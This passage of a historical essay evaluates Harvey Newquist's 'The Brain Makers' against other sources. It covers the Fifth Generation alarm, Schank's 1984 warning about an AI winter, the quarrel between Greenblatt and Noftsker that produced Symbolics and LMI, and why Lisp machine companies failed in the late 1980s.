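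Feigenbaum had a financial interest in the alarm, since he had co-founded two companies in the field that the book told Americans to develop, and one of them went public that December. But this is weak evidence that he exaggerated for money. He had been making his argument about knowledge for twelve years before he had a company, and if Friedland is right, the buyers of those shares cared more about biotechnology.

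McCarthy's review is milder than its best-known phrase, "apocalyptic language," suggests. He used the phrase to object to suggestions that only one country's computer industry could survive. He was describing the general publicity around the Japanese project, which Western computer scientists were using to spur on their governments, and he didn't apply the phrase to the book itself. He called its authors "properly cautious" about what kind of American project to start.

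McCarthy disagreed with the Japanese project mainly about what could be planned. The project had borrowed about 40 engineers, all under 35, from computer companies for three years each. McCarthy had little doubt that they could build their new computers, but he thought giving programs common sense required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". He wanted governments to fund researchers' own proposals instead of a central plan. He had an interest in the matter, since common sense was his speciality, but the project's end in 1992 bore out his doubts about its grander goals.

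Feigenbaum later told the Computer History Museum reunion that DARPA had used the Japanese threat as an "excuse" to get more money for AI research that the agency had supported since the 1960s. He was describing DARPA's motives and did not say that he had doubted the threat himself.

### A friend's view and a reporter's

McCorduck was Feigenbaum's close friend and co-author, and had already written *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI research, so she was well placed to explain what he believed and why. But she had put her name to the same warning, so she had little reason to ask who might profit from it. A business reporter like Newquist would ask that first. His weakness is probably the one Moravec complained of, that he knew Stanford mainly through Feigenbaum's companies. Barger's outline fits this complaint because it never mentions the experiments of 1966 to 1968, and without them Feigenbaum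 looks more like a promoter than a scientist.

Neither Barger nor Moravec reports what Newquist wrote about Feigenbaum's character, but Feigenbaum was fairly frank about it himself. He told the Computer History Museum that he no longer understood why he had agreed to run the computer centre at 29, but "maybe it was time to try out being a big shot". He became department chairman partly because he hoped to gain some of the founding chairman's prestige. He then spent five years trying to shorten the average Stanford doctorate in computer science, but it still took five and a half years when he gave up. The ego in these stories is mild and self-mocking, though he may have been more modest in the interview, at 71, than he was at 47, when *The Fifth Generation* came out.

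### Schank and the warning of 1984

Roger Schank worked on getting computers to understand language, and thought that people store what they know as stories. Feigenbaum came to think that AI had made far too little use of this idea. In Barger's timeline, Schank founds the company Cognitive Systems in 1979 and "insists on BMW 'for safety'". Only Barger's line supports the detail about the car, and it may be a joke, though it fits a book about ego and greed.

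Schank was hard on his own field and on himself during a panel about the danger of inflated expectations at the AAAI conference in Austin in August 1984. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the panel as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Some accounts say Marvin Minsky gave the warning with him and others say John McDermott did, but the transcript supports neither account.

Drew McDermott, Schank's colleague at Yale, opened the discussion with a worst case for the next five years. In his scenario, the Pentagon's programme collapses, Japan gives up, every startup fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything called AI. He said that some people called this the "AI Winter", and he thought it unlikely.

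John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon, argued the opposite. He had built XCON, an expert system that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment, and he expected disappointed customers to become better informed and try again rather than turn against AI. But when someone in the audience asked for other successful systems, he named several but did not know how much money they saved.

Minsky was not on the panel. One panelist, the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop, mentioned that he had been at a seminar with Minsky in New York State earlier that week. Minsky may still have said something similar elsewhere at the conference. More likely, people later linked him with Schank because *Fortune* had reported both men's doubts about expert systems that year.

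Schank's warning was about big business, since he thought that newspapers and the public hardly mattered. Large corporations were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people to fill them. When those groups disappointed, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior officials at the Pentagon, which paid for much of the research. He also feared that startups and consulting were drawing young people away from science, a worry McCarthy had raised in his review the year before.

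Schank included himself in the criticism. He had just started another company, for educational software, and said its programs contained no AI. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do all the things he promised within ten years. "I haven't done them," he told the audience in Austin, and he now thought fifty years might not be enough.

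## Greenblatt, Noftsker and the company founders: does ego explain the collapse?

Eleven of the roughly ninety entries in Barger's synopsis concern Symbolics or LMI, more than he gives to any other companies. Both firms sold the machine that Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight designed at MIT. There were two firms because Greenblatt and Russell Noftsker could not agree on how to run a single company, so their quarrel is the book's best case for the idea that personalities shaped the business.

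### The meeting of February 1979

The fullest account of the quarrel is Noftsker's own, written in April 2007. After leaving MIT, he started a company in Southern California that made computerised industrial controls. It did well, and he found raising money in business "faster and less painful" than in academia. In February 1979 the main people behind the Lisp machine met him at MIT, and he offered to find the money for a company.

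By Noftsker's account, Greenblatt insisted on controlling any company the group formed and owning the largest share. Under Greenblatt's plan, customers would pay half the price when they ordered, and the founders would use the deposits to buy parts, build the machines themselves and take no pay until the customers had paid in full. Noftsker wanted to raise venture capital, pay people as they worked and bill customers on delivery. Nobody else accepted Greenblatt's terms, so the group gave him a year to get started on his own. Noftsker and Robert Adams incorporated Symbolics on 9 April 1980, just after that agreement lapsed. Noftsker also says that Symbolics offered Greenblatt the same share as its other senior technical founders.

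Greenblatt gives his side in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005). He presents his plan as common sense and doesn't mention demanding control. By his account, the laboratory had already built about 30 machines and had a working arrangement with outside contractors, and quite a number of buyers would pay $80,000 each in advance. He thought Noftsker's side had begun "throwing money around". He had also lost confidence in Noftsker, who he said had left the laboratory years earlier after "a falling out".

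Dan Weinreb, another founder of Symbolics, supports Noftsker. In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, he writes that Greenblatt wanted to be chief executive and take no outside investment, and that Greenblatt's colleagues were "extremely dubious" that he could run a company. Weinreb was defending his own firm against Richard Stallman, an MIT programmer who helped LMI and accused Symbolics of backstabbing.

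The Computer History Museum's *LISP Machines advertisement*, a neutral catalogue record, gives "funding strategy" as the cause of the split, and everyone agrees that funding played a part. The journalist Steven Levy also wrote in *Hackers* (1984) that Greenblatt demanded control, so the claim does not come only from the founders of Symbolics. At LMI, though, Greenblatt settled for being chief technical officer under Stephen Wyle, the son of a businessman who put in money. Greenblatt admits that most of the original team went to Symbolics. They had worked with him for years, and it's hard to believe they left only because they preferred venture capital.

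### LMI and its investors

LMI started with $10,000 of Greenblatt's money and about $100,000 from Wyle's father. Greenblatt told the Computer History Museum that deposits kept cash flow positive for a while. But LMI built every machine by hand, and Phillips, citing the book, says it had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. That year Texas Instruments rescued LMI by buying a quarter of the company. Barger says "new-machine hype" from Symbolics drove LMI to sell the stake, though Weinreb says the two firms rarely competed for a sale. By the end of 1984 Texas Instruments had tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed the design and decided to build its own Lisp machines in competition with LMI.

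Other investors now controlled LMI. By November 1985 they had put in $40 million, four times the company's 1984 sales. Phillips writes that LMI took at least as much venture capital as Symbolics, but she puts Symbolics' total at over $70 million. Greenblatt wanted to get out of hardware and sell software, but the presidents the investors brought in wanted to manufacture. He remembered them buying a circuit-testing machine for at least $750,000. After the bankruptcy, the company's expensive furniture filled the long bays of an old mill.

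Greenblatt's last complaint was about PICON, LMI's expert system for controlling industrial processes. In the summer of 1986, LMI was trying to raise more money from an investor who mainly wanted PICON when the team behind it left to found Gensym. Greenblatt accused them of stealing it, and LMI later sued and got a nominal settlement. Even he was not sure that the investment would have gone through if the team had stayed. Greenblatt may have wanted control out of vanity in 1979, but what happened to LMI gave him a good practical reason to want it too.

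### Noftsker at Symbolics

Symbolics raised just under $500,000 from founders, friends and a bank, and then $1.5 million from three venture capital firms in June 1981. Phillips cites only *The Brain Makers* for several stories about the next few years, and these stories are the best available guide to how the book portrays Noftsker.

Symbolics's new machine, the 3600, was due in July 1982 and still not ready in November. Investors would not pay until they saw one working. Noftsker sent the programmer Howard Cannon to Los Angeles, where Cannon got three machines running and received a Porsche as a reward.

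A much less flattering story begins in April 1984, when the investors thought Noftsker was spending too much and he stepped down as chief executive. His replacement began selling the next model before it was ready, so customers stopped ordering the 3600. The board brought Noftsker back. Phillips writes that he then shipped machines that did not work so that the company could record the sales, and had them fixed afterwards. Her only source is *The Brain Makers*. This is the most serious charge against him, and it is best treated as Newquist's allegation until someone finds a second source.

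Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, four MIT students, interviewed Noftsker and Newquist for *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 course paper. They found that nobody agreed on what the company was for. Noftsker told them it was never an AI company, while Newquist called it "the preeminent AI company". Symbolics's engineers largely decided what to build, and they built their own monitors because no supplier's were good enough for them. David Moon, a founder, said they had wasted a lot of time on early versions of products such as laser printers, which other firms soon made better and cheaper.

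The students also describe lavish offices, company cars and a firm spending "like a lottery winner". Weinreb, who disputed several of their other points, called this one "absolutely correct". But the students add that every AI company they looked at behaved the same way, so the spending is weak evidence about Noftsker's character.

Noftsker lost his job over a quarrel with Brian Sear, the company's president. Sear wanted to sell the software separately from the hardware, and Noftsker wanted to keep building expensive machines for Lisp programmers. Barger writes that Symbolics fired both men in 1988, while Phillips writes that they resigned. Noftsker wrote that he "retired". Graylin and colleagues, who had spoken to both Noftsker and Newquist, say that the board forced the two men out because it was tired of their arguing. Barger's version is therefore probably closer to what happened, and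 perhaps to what the book says.

### Cooper's billboard

Phil Cooper of Palladian Software had already built and sold one software company when he enrolled at MIT's business school to learn about AI. He was neither a programmer from the laboratory nor a professor. Phillips says Cooper used his 1984 master's thesis as a business plan and raised more than $20 million from investors including Kleiner Perkins, Morgan Stanley and Harvard University.

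Palladian's first product, the Financial Advisor, came out in August 1985 at $95,000. It contained the expertise of MIT business professors on how a company should judge large investments. Barger says that Palladian released it "despite tons of bugs" and that Cooper "spends money like no one else". He gives no examples of the spending, but Phillips, drawing on the book, describes a billboard that Cooper bought near MIT in 1987. It had a picture of Cooper and his employees, and it listed the Garden of Eden, Plymouth Rock, Kitty Hawk and "AI Alley", the local cluster of AI firms, as history's great beginnings.

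Palladian's revenue probably never passed $3 million a year. Cooper resigned in August 1987, and the company closed in May 1989. Its second product, for planning factory operations, had cost $136,000 a copy. Palladian sold the whole product to Carnegie Group, another AI firm, for $30,000. Phillips quotes Newquist's comment that Carnegie "couldn't make [Palladian's software] work". Carnegie then moved the program to personal computers and cut the price to $4,000.

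Cooper told Phillips that the company had tied itself too closely to Lisp and to Symbolics machines. This is a more flattering explanation than bugs, but it can't fully explain the failure. Palladian announced a version of its financial product for an ordinary workstation in March 1987, and Cooper was gone five months later. The case that a firm failed through its own faults is stronger for Palladian than for any other firm discussed here.

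### How the Lisp machine lost its advantage

The Lisp machine was a sensible idea when Greenblatt and Knight had it. MIT had been running Lisp on the PDP-10, a large shared computer. Lisp stores everything as lists, and each link in a list on the PDP-10 was an 18-bit address, so a program could refer to only 262,144 memory locations. A big expert system could need far more. The new machine had longer addresses. It also tagged each piece of data as a number, a list or something else, using four of the original 32 bits. The hardware could check these tags while a program ran, whereas an ordinary computer needed extra instructions. Programs were also shorter. A small factorial function from Knight's thesis, reproduced by Graylin and colleagues, took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on his machine.

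Ordinary computers then got longer addresses and faster chips, and Weinreb says programmers found new ways of making Lisp run well on them. The result was "good enough for most purposes", though not as good as a Symbolics machine. In 1988 a Symbolics 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000. Sun Microsystems workstations started at $14,000 and also ran plenty of other software.

Six years before Newquist published a book with "ego" and "greed" in its subtitle, he attributed the trouble to price and a shortage of users. Graylin and colleagues quote his industry report for 1988, in which he wrote that, given the cost of Lisp machines, "it was inevitable that users would look for alternate sources". He also suspected that the 7,000 or so Lisp machines in the world might outnumber the experienced Lisp programmers, though Weinreb thought that comparison was hyperbole.

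### Testing ego against the other explanations

Texas Instruments and Xerox are the best test of the ego explanation, because both made Lisp machines but were large corporations with professional managers and other sources of income, not startups run by feuding hackers. Phillips reports that Xerox moved its AI unit into a separate company in 1988 and shut it down in 1989, and that Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machines early in 1991. Together with LMI and Symbolics, they had held 92% of the market in 1986. LMI and Symbolics had both gone bankrupt by early 1993.

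Cheap general-purpose computers explain all four cases, including Xerox and Texas Instruments, which Greenblatt's stubbornness and Noftsker's spending can't explain. Even Moravec, who disliked the book, gave the same cause, saying that the bubble began to leak when cheap workstations could run Lisp as well as the special machines.

The move from Lisp to ordinary languages was the software half of the same change. Corporate customers kept their data in systems written in other languages, and connecting a Lisp program to them took programmers who were scarce and expensive. Phillips found that firms that left Lisp early, or had never depended on it, did better than those, such as Teknowledge, that changed late. The team that walked out of LMI also did far better once it was no longer part of a Lisp machine company. As Gensym, it kept selling software for industrial control, went public in 1996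 and had annual revenue of $35 million when Phillips wrote.

A shortage of customers was also a cause, but it resulted mostly from the price of the machines. Patrick Winston told Graylin and colleagues that Symbolics was "doomed" from the start because it sold machines for writing AI programs and ignored the market for running finished ones. Weinreb objects that Symbolics did try to reach that market by getting other companies to build products on its machines. Only one did, a maker of design software called ICAD. The rest didn't want to sell a product that needed such expensive and specialised hardware.

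Noftsker blames investors. In December 1979 he and Jack Holloway, a fellow founder, sketched a plan for a single-chip workstation that would run ten million instructions a second and sell for $5,000 by the summer of 1984. They also wanted a manufacturer of ordinary chips to build the Lisp machine's tags into its products within the decade. Three of Symbolics' venture capitalists did not believe in the idea. Graylin and colleagues add that investors later made the company delay or cut a cheaper chip and a joint project with Intel.

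The investors had good reason to be doubtful, however. Noftsker says that a VAX, a standard minicomputer of the time, managed barely one million instructions a second and cost well over $150,000. The plan therefore meant ten times the speed at a thirtieth of the price, a 300-fold improvement in four and a half years. Chips that doubled in power every 18 months would have improved eightfold. Single-chip computers were already better value than minicomputers, so the real gap was smaller, but still very large. Noftsker's explanation also covers only his own company, and it conveniently moves the blame away from him. He does agree that the speed of ordinary chips finally beat Symbolics.

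Moravec thought "naivete and dilettantism" deserved as much emphasis as genius, ego and greed, since most of the founders were unprepared for business. Phillips puts inexperienced, academic management first on her list of causes. This fits Greenblatt and many of the Symbolics engineers, but not Cooper, who had sold a company before. Investors later paid for experienced managers, but this did not help much. LMI's last two leaders came from senior posts at Texas Instruments and Digital Equipment, and Sear came from the electronics firm GenRad.

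Knight, who helped found Symbolics, told Phillips that its management was never better than mediocre, but that the company would probably have struggled even with good managers. That seems right. Personality affected how much money each firm lost and how soon it failed. Greenblatt's reluctance to take investment left LMI short of capital early on, and Symbolics, which raised more, outlasted it by almost six years. Symbolics also signed ten-year leases in 1986 for offices it turned out not to need. Humbler founders would probably have lost less money but still ended up without a market for Lisp machines.

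There is less evidence for greed than for ego. Greenblatt put in his own savings, and according to Noftsker, Symbolics offered its main rival an equal share. If Newquist is right about the sales of machines that did not work, those sales would be evidence of greed, though a company trying to survive might do the same.

### A spy plane and a wrong date

Noftsker corrected one point in *The Brain Makers*, which has him working on the SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, before he joined the MIT laboratory in 1965. He was actually working for Philco-Ford on an Air Force project for controlling interceptor aircraft. He guessed that Newquist or an editor had confused this job with consulting he did in the mid-1970s on a metal problem at the factory that made the SR-71's engines.

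This mistake is small, has a plausible, innocent cause, and has no bearing on what happened at Symbolics. But it suggests that nobody checked this part of the portrait with Noftsker, so other personal details in the book also need a second source. It also made his life sound more exciting than it was, a common error in books that tell history through colourful people. He corrected it in a short autobiography, not a review, so the correction doesn't imply that he endorsed the rest.

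Early readers mostly reacted to the book's colourful storytelling. Nagle, who thought the book trashed the major players, used the word "debacle" for four companies in a row. The reviews that Newquist quotes on his website praise the storytelling. Omni said the book had the "high drama and unexpected revelations of a celebrity memoir", and The Washington Times called it "fascinating and engrossing" and said it held lessons for the whole industry.

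Moravec made the most specific complaint, writing that the book "never misses an opportunity to sneer at academics" and "fawns" over executives from the best business schools. He allowed that it was "pretty interesting" within its one-sided scope. The sneering is plausible, since Moravec says the text is full of variations on the word "geek", but the fawning is harder to reconcile with Barger's synopsis, in which Cooper wastes money, the sales and marketing people are clueless, and the managers who replace Noftsker and Sear flounder. Newquist may have admired executives in general, but he seems to have been hard on several he wrote about.

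Moravec also called the book's technical explanations "poor to inane". In the same review he dated *Perceptrons* to 1965, four years too early, though Barger's outline of the book has the right year. He also wrote that IntelliCorp, Teknowledge and Gold Hill "evaporated with the 1980s", but all three were still in business in 1999. His mistake about *Perceptrons* is about as serious as Newquist's about the aeroplane. His criticism of the technical passages may well be fair, since a robotics researcher can forget a date and still recognise a bad explanation of how a program works.
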